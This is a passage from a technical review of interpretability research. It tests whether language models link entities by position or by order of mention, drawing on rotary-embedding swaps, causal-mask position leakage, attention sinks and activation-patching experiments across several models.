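The exception was a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question. One context was "A: Negative" followed by "C: Positive", and the other swapped the letters. The model then had to classify a film review by giving the right letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

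They copied hidden states from one context into the other, starting with the ends of the lines. Copying only the last token of each option, such as "ative" in "Negative", and the space after it changed nearly all the answers. These tokens and their identifiers were the same in both contexts, since "Negative" came first each time. Only the letters differed, so the state at the end of the option must have contained the letter itself, which is called direct binding.

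Swapping positions would probably not have exposed this exception, because when an option's hidden state already contains its letter, the model can find the letter wherever the option appears to be.

### The argument from swapped positions

The case for position independence has three steps:

1. If the model used position to link names to countries, swapping the positions of the two countries would swap its answers.
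2. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions, and the answers did not swap.
3. So the model does not use position to link names to countries.

The second step is well supported for this task, but the first depends on the unstated assumption that changing the rotation changes all the position information the model uses.

In this experiment, the rotation affected only how the question's tokens attended to the moved keys. The hidden state of "Thailand" came from the unedited run, where "Thailand" came after Alice's sentence and "France" came before Bob's. If an early layer had recorded in that state that "Thailand" was the second country, the information would have moved with the state, and the model could have used it to answer correctly after the swap.

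An identifier could be such a record. Feng and Steinhardt define the first pair's identifier as 0 and the second's as 1, so in these contexts the identifier always matches the order of mention. Their difference vector is the average vector for the second country minus the average vector for the first, so it would contain any marker of order. A model that labelled its pairs "first" and "second" would therefore pass the replacement test, the position test and the identifier test.

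The results for different sentence layouts fit this reading. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers in capitals contexts with three pairs with difference vectors estimated from other tasks. Vectors from the "respectively" contexts gave 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the task's own vectors and 0.33 for guessing. With two pairs, the names are nine tokens apart in the ordinary layout and two apart in the "respectively" layout, but their order is the same. The identifiers therefore seem to depend little on the number of tokens between names.

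*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later reported that hidden states store order and that editing this information changes the bindings. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe retrieval by a "positional mechanism" as the prevailing view. By position they mean a pair's place in the list, while Feng and Steinhardt changed the position number used in the rotation, so the two findings are compatible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that the earlier study covered only two or three pairs, and find that retrieval by place in the list becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

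The context was frozen, so the swap also could not show whether the model had relied on the distance between "Bob" and "Thailand" when it gave them the same identifier.

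## Position information from the causal mask and the first token

Besides the rotation, a model can get position information from the causal mask, which stays the same when an experimenter rotates a key.

### Counting earlier tokens

A token at index $i$ can attend to $i+1$ tokens, including itself. If all the scores are equal, each of these tokens gets a weight of $1/(i+1)$. The first token therefore gets 1/5 of the attention at index 4 and 1/100 at index 99. If the first token's value has a 1 in some coordinate where every other value has a 0, the head's output has $1/(i+1)$ in that coordinate. Adding the output to the hidden state records the token's index there.

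This works only if the first token differs from the others. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that a model without position encodings gives the same output at every index when all its input tokens are identical. Attention then averages copies of a single vector, and the average is the same for five copies as for a hundred. Many models meet the condition by putting a special start token in front of every text.

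The record becomes less precise as the text goes on. Between index 4 and index 5, $1/(i+1)$ falls from 0.200 to 0.167, but between 99 and 100 it falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), a model needs ever larger parameters to distinguish neighbouring positions later in the text.

The mask has this effect in models with RoPE too. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, consider a head whose score is a function $f$ of the relative offset alone. Its attention weights are

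$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on the offset, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms. For example, with $f(d) = -d/2$, a token's weight on itself is 1 at index 0, 0.62 at index 1, 0.43 at index 4 and 0.40 at index 9. It hardly changes after that, because distant tokens add almost nothing to the sum. A head that attends mainly to nearby tokens can therefore distinguish the first few indexes from later ones, but not index 50 from index 100.

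### The first token's fixed state

At index 0 the softmax has only one score to work with, so the weight is 1 whatever the score is. Leaving out normalisation, the first token's hidden state changes in each layer according to

$$h_0^{l} = h_0^{l-1} + W_O W_V h_0^{l-1} + f_0^{l}$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices of all the heads together. The feed-forward output $f_0^l$ also depends only on this token's state. The whole sequence of states therefore follows from the token's embedding, and the rotation plays no part in it. An experimenter could change the first token's apparent position to 500 in every layer and recompute everything, and its hidden state would stay the same. Only later tokens' attention to it would change.

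Ruscio and colleagues checked this with eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which both add a start token automatically. The state at index 0 was identical across prompts in every layer they measured. Its norm was also about 14 times that of a typical state in the middle of the text.

Later tokens can therefore read a distinctive vector that is always in the same place. In many heads it is an attention sink, drawing much of the attention from later tokens. To find out whether sinks depend on the token or on its index, Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to index 8 in the input without changing the rotation. The sink moved with the token, though not completely. In the head that attended most to index 8, that index got an average attention weight of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. Index 0 still got 0.59 in one of Llama's heads.

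When an uncommon word replaced the start token at index 0, the strongest attention to that index fell below 0.05 in Llama, so Llama's attention sink depends largely on the start token. For Mistral, the value is reported only as below 0.40, which is no evidence of a drop because the normal value was 0.27. Qwen-2.5-3B has no start token, and whatever token comes first becomes a sink.

Qwen's first token varies, so heads that attend to it can pass on information about which token it was. In 300 prompts that differed only in their first token, the token's identity explained 91 per cent of the variation along the main direction of one head's output at index 64, 86 per cent for a second head and 17 per cent for a third.

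### Models trained without position encodings

Researchers first studied the causal mask as a source of position information in models without position encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the largest size, perplexity was 13.10 without position encodings, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi.

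They then trained a small network, or probe, to predict each token's index from its hidden state. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer but detected position information within four layers. By the middle layers it was about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors, with the best predictions near the start of the text. The models also used word order. Shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11.

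Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each position. To test this, they trained models to fill in missing words without a causal mask. Perplexity was about 4 with position encodings and 147 without them.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that, with suitable weights, the first layer can recover each token's exact index. Later layers can then compute attention scores by adding a content term and a relative-distance term. In the small models trained for the paper, attention patterns were closest to those of T5, which adds a learned number to the score for each distance.

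Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the mask imitates a position encoding in this way. For *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, they trained two-layer attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items, in which the item that matched the question was always the first or the last. With RoPE, the networks learned to favour both ends. With only a causal mask, they learned to favour the first item but not the last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask gives only a preference for early tokens. However, a failure to learn in such a small network does not contradict a proof about what is possible with the right weights. Haviv and colleagues' probes also recovered approximate indexes from larger models.

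Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps and then without it for 2,000. Its loss matched that of a model trained with RoPE for all 16,000 steps. A model trained with RoPE can therefore quickly learn to work without it, but this result does not show how much the model relied on the causal mask before RoPE was removed.

### Why the mask favours some tokens

The mask also affects attention scores through the hidden states that earlier layers produce. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model with no learned matrices and no position encoding. In the simplest case, the embeddings have length 1 and are on average at right angles to each other. After the first layer, each token has the same dot product with every earlier token. But later tokens average over more vectors, which makes their hidden states shorter. The next layer divides each state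 by its length, so the dot product is higher for later keys. For a query at index 9, the paper's formula gives a score of 0.068 for the first token and 0.106 for the token just before the query. This fits an earlier proof that the variance of hidden states in an untrained network falls as the index grows, described in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024).

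Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, all of which use RoPE. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 texts and all heads in a layer, then subtracted the mean for each offset. If the average score depended only on the offset, nothing would remain. From the second layer on, a pattern remained in all three models, with values between about −1 and 1, compared with a typical range of −10 to 10 for the scores themselves. The pattern was uneven mainly at the first few keys. In simulations it disappeared without the causal mask, but Kim and colleagues did not remove the mask from the trained models. They attribute the pattern in those models to the mask because it resembles the simulated one.

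Over many layers, the mask also affects how much each token contributes to the final state. Suppose three tokens attend evenly and each layer replaces their states with the attention output. After one layer, each token contributes one third of the last token's state. After two layers, the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the first token also contributes through the second. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added, provided the weight matrices stay within bounds. In their analysis of slowly rotating pairs, RoPE favours nearby tokens in each layer, but adding layers still shifts influence towards the start.

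Real transformers add the attention output to the existing hidden state, which keeps more of the token's own content. In the three-token example, if each layer weights the old state and the attention output equally, the shares of the first, middle and last tokens after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token contributes least. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that other tokens keep a share if the weights on the attention output have a finite sum over infinitely many layers. If every layer gives attention the same positive weight, the first token's share still approaches 1 as layers are added.

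*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that multiplying attention matrices in this way shows how information is routed, not how much a token affects the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing their results with the measured influence of input tokens across 30 model-dataset combinations. Taking the existing hidden state into account reduced the average discrepancy from 0.62 to 0.09.

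The preference for both ends of the text exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. This is expected because the rotation favours no offset on average when queries and keys are random. Chowdhury also attributes attention sinks to this geometry. But the geometry would be the same for any first token, and Llama's sink nearly vanished when an uncommon word came first, so training must also contribute.

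### Measuring absolute position in RoPE models

To measure how much absolute position affects a head's scores, Ruscio and colleagues fitted two regressions. The baseline predicts a score from the relative offset, with a separate free number for every offset. This matters because a straight line could not follow RoPE's cosines and would mistake part of their shape for absolute position. The full regression also includes the indexes of the query and the key. The measure, which they call leakage, is the additional share of variance that the full regression explains:

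$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

The experiments used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, with 4,000 query-key pairs sampled per head. The three main models were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with Llama-3.2-3B replacing the 1B version in some experiments. The highest value for any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Llama's average was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the effect does not depend on meaning.

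They then changed the attention computation in three ways, without retraining. One change removed the rotation, another assigned the rotation frequencies to the wrong coordinates, and the last removed the causal mask. The table gives the average leakage over all heads.

| Model | Unchanged | No rotation | Scrambled rotation | No causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 (2.9 times) | 0.0388 (2.7 times) | 0.0051 (35%) |
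| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 (3.2 times) | 0.0370 (2.4 times) | 0.0014 (9%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0391 (2.1 times) | 0.0386 (2.1 times) | 0.0022 (12%) |

Disabling the rotation increased the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to position information in the hidden states that the rotation normally obscures. Part of the increase may have a simpler cause, because leakage is measured as a share of the total variance. Removing the rotation also removes variance due to the offset, so absolute position's share can grow even if the variance it causes does not. Under both explanations, absolute position still affects the scores without the rotation.

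Ruscio and colleagues treat the leakage as a sum of two parts:

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{unchanged}} = \Delta R^2_{\text{mask}} + \Delta R^2_{\text{hidden state}}$$

They attribute whatever remains after removing the mask to the hidden states, and the rest to the mask. This assumes that the two contributions add, which they say is approximately true. Removing the mask also changes the hidden states, since every token can now attend to later ones, which never happened in training. As an indirect check, they point out that the two ways of disabling the rotation had nearly identical effects. That is true of Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen the factors were 3.2 and 2.4.

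Another problem with the division into two parts is that they are not separate routes. The number of terms in the softmax changes the attention weights, but the regressions predict the scores that go into the softmax. The mask can therefore affect the measure only through the hidden states from earlier layers.

The exact percentages are doubtful too. An average over all layers must lie within the range of the single-layer values, but the paper reports that without the mask, 50 to 70 per cent of the leakage remains in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B and only 35 per cent remains overall. The overall figures for Qwen and Mistral are also below their single-layer ranges. The finding that removing the mask greatly reduces leakage is more secure than the figure of 9 to 35 per cent.

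Most of the leakage is near the start of the text, as the next table shows for two of the models.

| Index of the query | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, no mask | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

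The decline matches the behaviour of $Z_i$, which changes most over the first few tokens. In Llama, removing the mask clearly reduces leakage only for the first five queries, whereas in Qwen it does so throughout. The first row covers queries at indexes 0 to 4, which form only 15 query-key pairs under a causal mask, and five of those pairs include the first token's key. In Llama the first token is always the start token, so its unusual key can look like an effect of position in this row.

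Ruscio and colleagues tested the start token's contribution in Llama-3.2-3B with the mask removed. Leakage for the first five queries was 0.115. Replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token reduced it by about 40 per cent, to 0.068. Replacing the first token's hidden state in layer 11 with an average from the middle of the text reduced it to 0.089. Doing the same in every layer raised it to 0.147. They attribute this increase to new differences between prompts at a position that is normally the same in every prompt. They have not identified the source of the remaining 60 per cent.

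Without the mask, the first token can attend to the whole text, so its state no longer depends only on its embedding. The experiment therefore supports the view that the start token provides position information, but it does not directly test the fixed sequence of states that the mask produces.

Smaller edits mostly failed to remove the leakage from Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting the direction in the hidden state that best predicts position reduced the leakage by 3 per cent. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8 per cent, less than the 17 per cent reduction from switching off 52 random heads. An experimenter therefore cannot expect to remove absolute position by deleting one direction or a few heads.

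### What a rotary edit leaves in place

Changing the apparent position of "Thailand" from 8 to 3 does not change how many tokens it can attend to. If the model recomputes its hidden states, a head that attends evenly still gives each of nine tokens a weight of 1/9. If "Thailand" were actually at sequence index 3, the head would give each of four tokens a weight of 1/4. If the hidden states are frozen, the state of "Thailand" already contains whatever the original nine-token average added.

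This matters for Feng and Steinhardt's experiment because their sentences are short, with the countries at indexes 7 and 16. A head that attends evenly could give the first token a weight of 1/8 (0.125) when processing "France" and 1/17 (0.059) when processing "Thailand". After the rotations are swapped, the model could still use the resulting differences between the two hidden states to tell which country is which. The standard sentence about John and Mary has only 15 tokens, so it is also entirely within the range where Ruscio and colleagues found most of the leakage.

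A long preamble would weaken this signal. With 100 more tokens in front, the two weights would be 0.0093 and 0.0085. The model could still distinguish the countries by order of mention if it stores that order separately.

Ruscio and colleagues show that position information can remain in a RoPE model after an experimenter changes or removes the rotation. They did not study LLaMA-30b, the model in the capitals experiment, or link this leakage to a model's answers, so their results do not show that LLaMA-30b used the leaked information to match names with countries.

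## Order of mention stored in hidden states

Swapping the rotations of two countries did not change which country LLaMA-30b linked to which name. Researchers use "position" for three different quantities, and whether this result shows that position plays no part in the link depends on which one is meant.

### Apparent position, token distance and order of mention

Apparent position is the number that sets a key's rotation. Token distance is how far apart two tokens are in the actual text. Order of mention is whether an item came first, second or third, regardless of how many tokens separate the items. In a list of short sentences of equal length, all three increase together, but different edits separate them. The table uses "Thailand" in "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." as its example.

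| Edit | Apparent position of "Thailand" | Distance from "France" | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 tokens after | second country |
| "It is raining." between the statements | 12 | 9 tokens after | second country |
| Swap the countries' rotations, hidden states frozen | 3 | 5 tokens after | second country |
| The two statements change places in the text | 3 | 5 tokens before | first country |

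The filler sentence adds four tokens, which increases the distance between the countries, but "Thailand" is still the second one. The rotary edit changes only the number used in the rotation, and the frozen hidden state of "Thailand" keeps any record that another country came first. Suppose the state is the sum of a vector $c$ for the country and a vector $o_2$ that marks second place. After the edit, the key and value are

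$$k = R(3)\,W_K(c + o_2), \qquad v = W_V(c + o_2)$$

The marker is in both. The new rotation can change how strongly a head responds to it, especially if the head relies on fast pairs, but it can't turn $o_2$ into the marker for first place.

A model could produce such a marker much as it can count tokens with the causal mask. For example, a hypothetical head could attend equally to the start token and to every country so far, and ignore all other words. The start token would get a weight of 1/2 at the first country, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. Filler wouldn't affect these weights. If the head used only slow pairs, a small rotary edit would hardly affect them either, even if the model recomputed its hidden states. Such a head would let the model count items without measuring distances.

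### Moving down a list of boxes

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* tested Llama-2-7B on 1,000 contexts with seven statements each. One context placed coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on, and ended with "Box Z contains the". The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the hidden states of the box's letter in that last sentence. In middle layers such as layer 8, one direction arranged the boxes by their order of mention, regardless of their letters.

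To find out whether the model uses this direction, they edited the state $x$ of the first box:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $B$ gives the state's coordinates in a small subspace that contains the order direction, $v$ is one step along that direction, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the edit. The boxes in the example contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. With one to six steps, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The answer moved down the list by one item per step, except at three steps, where the model repeated "map" instead of answering "coat". The same kind of edit worked in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

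Later boxes also have higher token indexes, so the direction could encode the index instead of the order. The researchers added phrases of various lengths before the list and found almost no correlation between a phrase's length and the box's place along the direction. So the direction doesn't simply record the index, but it could still record distances within the list, because an opening phrase moves every box by the same amount.

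In a more demanding test, a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first statement pushed the second box beyond the last index of the original list. If one step along the direction had meant a fixed number of tokens, it would now have pointed to an "ah". But the edit still worked much as before, and the model gave the second box's contents.

The direction also seems to record order of mention rather than the relation between a box and its contents. When the researchers replaced the statements with phrases such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around", a box and the object mentioned with it still had similar places along the direction.

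All these states came from the question, whereas the rotary swap moved keys in the context. The result therefore does not show whether the context's hidden states also store order of mention.

### Order in the context's own states

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* with short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then answers a question about what a character believes a container holds.

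One proposal is that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The hidden state of a drink also contains the IDs of its character and container. To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model finds the drink with the matching character and container IDs. It first retrieves only that drink's own ID, "second", and in later layers uses this ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

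Patching can separate the two steps because there is a delay between them. In one experiment, the right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. A source story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the source run into the original run. The model answered "tea" when they did this after layer 56, and "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52.

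"Beer" was not the correct answer for either story, but it was the first drink mentioned in the original. So in those layers, the copied state contained the answer's place in the order of mention but not yet the word itself.

The next experiment is directly relevant to the rotary swap because the researchers edited hidden states in the context. The source story was the original with the two sentences exchanged, so "beer" was the first drink in the original and the second in the source. The researchers replaced the hidden state of each drink with the state of the same word from the source run. The drinks kept their places in the text, and each patched state got the rotation for its place in the original. Even so, patching between layers 33 and 38 switched the answer to the other drink. Patching earlier layers did not, as one would expect if those states contained the word but not yet its order.

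Swapping the sentences also changes each drink's token index, so this experiment alone can't show that the copied states contained order rather than an index. With only two drinks, the second is also the last, so the experiment can't distinguish between those either. The interjection test in the box study addresses the index problem, but only for states in the question.

Freezing also affected the results when Prakash and colleagues copied reversed marks into the characters and containers between layers 20 and 34. The answer changed only if they froze the hidden states of the drinks. Without freezing, the new marks reached both the drinks and the question. These marks still matched each other, so the model gave its original answer.

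### Three ways to retrieve an item

Order of mention is less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied lists of up to 20 groups of related words, and separated three retrieval mechanisms with pairs of prompts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

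They copied the hidden state of the source prompt's last token into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism would produce a different result.

| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the queried pair in the list, here the second | jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question, here Ann | ale |
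| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, here "pie" | pie |

"Positional" here means order of mention. The reflexive mechanism exists because of the causal mask. If the question is "Who loves tea?" and the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list, the hidden state of "Tim" cannot contain "tea" for the question to match. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" in the hidden state of "tea", retrieve the pointer, and follow it to "Tim".

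One experiment tested whether the copied state contained a pointer or the answer itself, using source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list. When it was in the middle, that mechanism predicted only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters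 showed the same pattern.

The researchers summarised the results with a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the indexes of the groups that the three mechanisms select, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the data. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle. The other two terms each favour a single group. A softmax over the scores gave a similarity of 0.95 with the model's answer probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Always choosing the group at $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

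That comparison understates the role of order. Without the lexical and reflexive terms, the bell curve scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Order therefore accounts for much of the behaviour when the formula allows it to be imprecise. The patching also makes the three mechanisms select different groups, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all select the same one. The 20 per cent figure shows how often order determines the answer when the mechanisms conflict, not how much it contributes to ordinary answers.

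Lists with more groups also contain more tokens. To separate the two effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list. The results changed only slightly, so the loss of precision depends mainly on the number of groups. But with 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 in all, the positional mechanism almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Very long filler can therefore degrade the model's record of the order of mention, even though the order itself doesn't change.

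A list of two pairs has a beginning and an end but no middle, so the model should rely mainly on order. This may explain why the model still answered "Lima" for Alice when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the hidden state of "France" with that of "Peru" from a prompt about Carol. The lexical mechanism would have had no match for Alice, but the positional one would still have selected the first country. In a longer list, the same replacement might work less well in the middle.

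### A vector that selects the second fact

If hidden states store order of mention the same way for every list, a vector estimated from some lists should redirect answers in others. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with lists of four facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth".

Let $h(C, q_p)$ be the hidden state of the prompt's last token when the context is $C$ and the question asks about the fact at place $p$. The ordinal vector from place $p$ to place $p'$ is the average change in this state when the question changes:

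$$v^{p \to p'} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[h(C, q_{p'}) - h(C, q_p)\big]$$

The average is taken over lists with many different names and foods, and each name appears at each place, so the result should mostly reflect the difference between one place and another. Zhou then took a list of new names and foods, asked what Petra eats, and added $v^{1 \to 2}$ once. If the vector represents "second fact instead of first", the model should answer "amaranth".

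The next table shows how often each model gave the designated answer, as a percentage of 12,288 cases per model covering all 12 changes of place. In the last row, Zhou replaced the state with the one the model produces when asked about the designated fact, which shows how much an edit to this one state can achieve.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
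| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The model's own state for the designated question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

In Llama the vector works less than half the time, but still far too often for chance to explain. Copying a whole hidden state from a different list works better in Llama. If the other list's question was about its third fact, for example, a successful copy makes the model answer with the third fact in the list it was given. Copying succeeded in 51.3 per cent of cases in Llama, compared with 80.9 in Qwen and 72.0 in Gemma.

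#### Facts or names

In these lists the third name always belongs to the third fact, so the vector might encode the order of the names instead of the order of the facts. Zhou separated these two possibilities with lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Here Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact.

For questions about someone like Carol, the hidden state was closer to the average state for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place in 99.2 per cent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 per cent in both Gemma and Llama. Results from editing the hidden states also favoured the fact's place. To move the answer from Carol's pear to the fourth fact, one can add the vector from second to fourth, which counts facts, or the one from third to fourth, which counts names. Vectors chosen by counting facts produced the designated answer in 65.3, 34.0 and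 12.1 per cent of cases in Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Vectors chosen by counting names never produced the predicted answer and mostly left the original answer unchanged.

#### Order or distance

Each fact in a regular list is also at a typical distance from the question. To separate distance from order, Zhou lengthened some facts with an opening clause, put filler lines between facts, or put a filler paragraph before the question. Suppose the second fact normally ends 20 tokens before the question. After a filler paragraph is added, the fourth fact may be the closest to that distance. A vector that encodes distance would then select the fourth fact, while one that encodes order would still select the second.

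When the two predictions differed, the model's answer matched the one based on order more often than the one based on distance, by 72.1 percentage points in Qwen, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. Zhou also tested a rule based on how many tokens the vector should move from the original fact. Answers matched the order prediction more often than this rule's prediction, by 60.7, 65.2 and 17.6 points respectively. Because filler also changes the position numbers used in the rotation, these results are evidence against apparent position as well as token distance.

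Zhou found similar results after reordering the four facts in lists about two people who each eat one thing and carry another. When the edit was meant to change the person, the vector for the original places selected the designated answer in 9.0 per cent of cases in Qwen, while the vector for the new places did so in 69.7 per cent. In Llama, the rate rose only from 6.2 to 15.7 per cent.

#### Crowding in longer lists

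Zhou describes the states with a simple sum:

$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon$$

The vector $c_C$ depends on the list, $a_p$ depends only on the queried fact's position in it, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Zhou calls the vectors $a_p$ fact addresses. In Qwen they explain 66 per cent of the variation between questions about the same list, so the sum describes that model well. It is an incomplete description of Llama and Gemma, where fact addresses explain only 49 and 29 per cent of this variation, respectively.

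In longer lists the addresses are closer together. With eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.25 in Llama and 0.13 in Gemma. The farther an address was from its nearest neighbour, the more reliably an ordinal vector could select it. Overall success in Qwen fell from 75.6 per cent with four facts to 33.7 per cent with eight, and the first fact was the easiest to select. This fits the finding that order becomes imprecise in the middle of a list. The reason may be that small errors are enough to confuse nearby addresses.

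The vector from the first address to a later one barely changed direction when Zhou removed the facts that followed, which is consistent with the causal mask.

The use of order also emerges during training. In an early published checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-7B, switching the question from one person to another changed the hidden state in the same direction whichever person came first. After 42 billion training tokens, swapping the order of the facts reversed this direction, as expected if the state encodes order. At that point the model answered only half the questions correctly.

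Zhou edited only the state at the end of the question, mostly with templated lists. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the success rate fell to 44.5 per cent in Qwen, 42.4 in Gemma and 14.0 in Llama. Evidence that the context's states also store order comes instead from the experiment with reversed stories and from one in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues exchanged the states of the same words between two versions of a list. Gemma-2-2b used the order stored in those states in layers 12 to 19.

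### Position independence reconsidered

The argument for position independence depends on the assumption that changing the rotation changes all the position information the model uses. These experiments show that this assumption does not hold for RoPE models in general. Several of the models store order of mention in hidden states, and editing this information changes their answers while the rotation stays the same.

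The swap of rotations and the experiment with reversed stories are nearly mirror images of each other.

| Experiment | Apparent positions | Order stored in the hidden states | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the countries' rotations (LLaMA-30b) | exchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Copy in the drinks' states from the reversed story (Llama-3-70B) | unchanged | exchanged | switches |

Binding by order of mention predicts both results, so the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found may simply be ordinals.

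This is still an inference about LLaMA-30b, because none of the later studies tested that model. The inference is fairly strong, since the study of boxes found an order direction in both the LLaMA and Pythia families, where the identifiers also appeared. The two experiments in the table also used different models and tasks. An experiment could resolve the question for LLaMA-30b by swapping the sentences in the text and checking whether each country's identifier moves with its person or stays with its place in the order.

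A model can get its identifiers from the order of mention and match them by similarity, without doing arithmetic on positions. This is compatible with an earlier result that seems to count against ordinals, in which the model could also use artificial identifiers, including combinations with negative coefficients that correspond to no position in a list. With similarity matching, an artificial vector would work if the name and its country both had it and the other pair had a different one.

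Feng and Steinhardt have a good reply. They wrote that they were studying how hidden states store information about the context, "and not how" the model constructs those states. They claim that a country's state has the same function wherever the question's tokens appear to read it from, and the swap supports that over the nine tokens they tested. They also required an identifier to be independent of the particular name and country, but not of the order in which the pairs appeared.

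The reply defends the claim about reading, but not the broader conclusion that binding is independent of position. Their description of the prediction as one about permuting the order of the states could easily suggest that order of mention does not matter. However, their edit permuted only the positions from which the model read the countries, not the order in which it had processed them.

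## Choosing the layers and the vectors to edit

Feng and Steinhardt's swap changed only how the question's tokens read the countries. Editing a network at another point can lead to a different conclusion about whether position causes an effect. Experiments from 2026 on a robot controller, a protein model and a language model show how much that conclusion depends on the choice of layer and vector.

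### One layer or the layers before it

The robot controller π0.5 takes camera images and an instruction and produces 50 actions at a time, with one token per action. It starts from random noise and refines all 50 actions together over ten steps. In some layers the first and last action tokens attract extra attention, so an earlier study called them sinks. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RoPE produces this extra attention.

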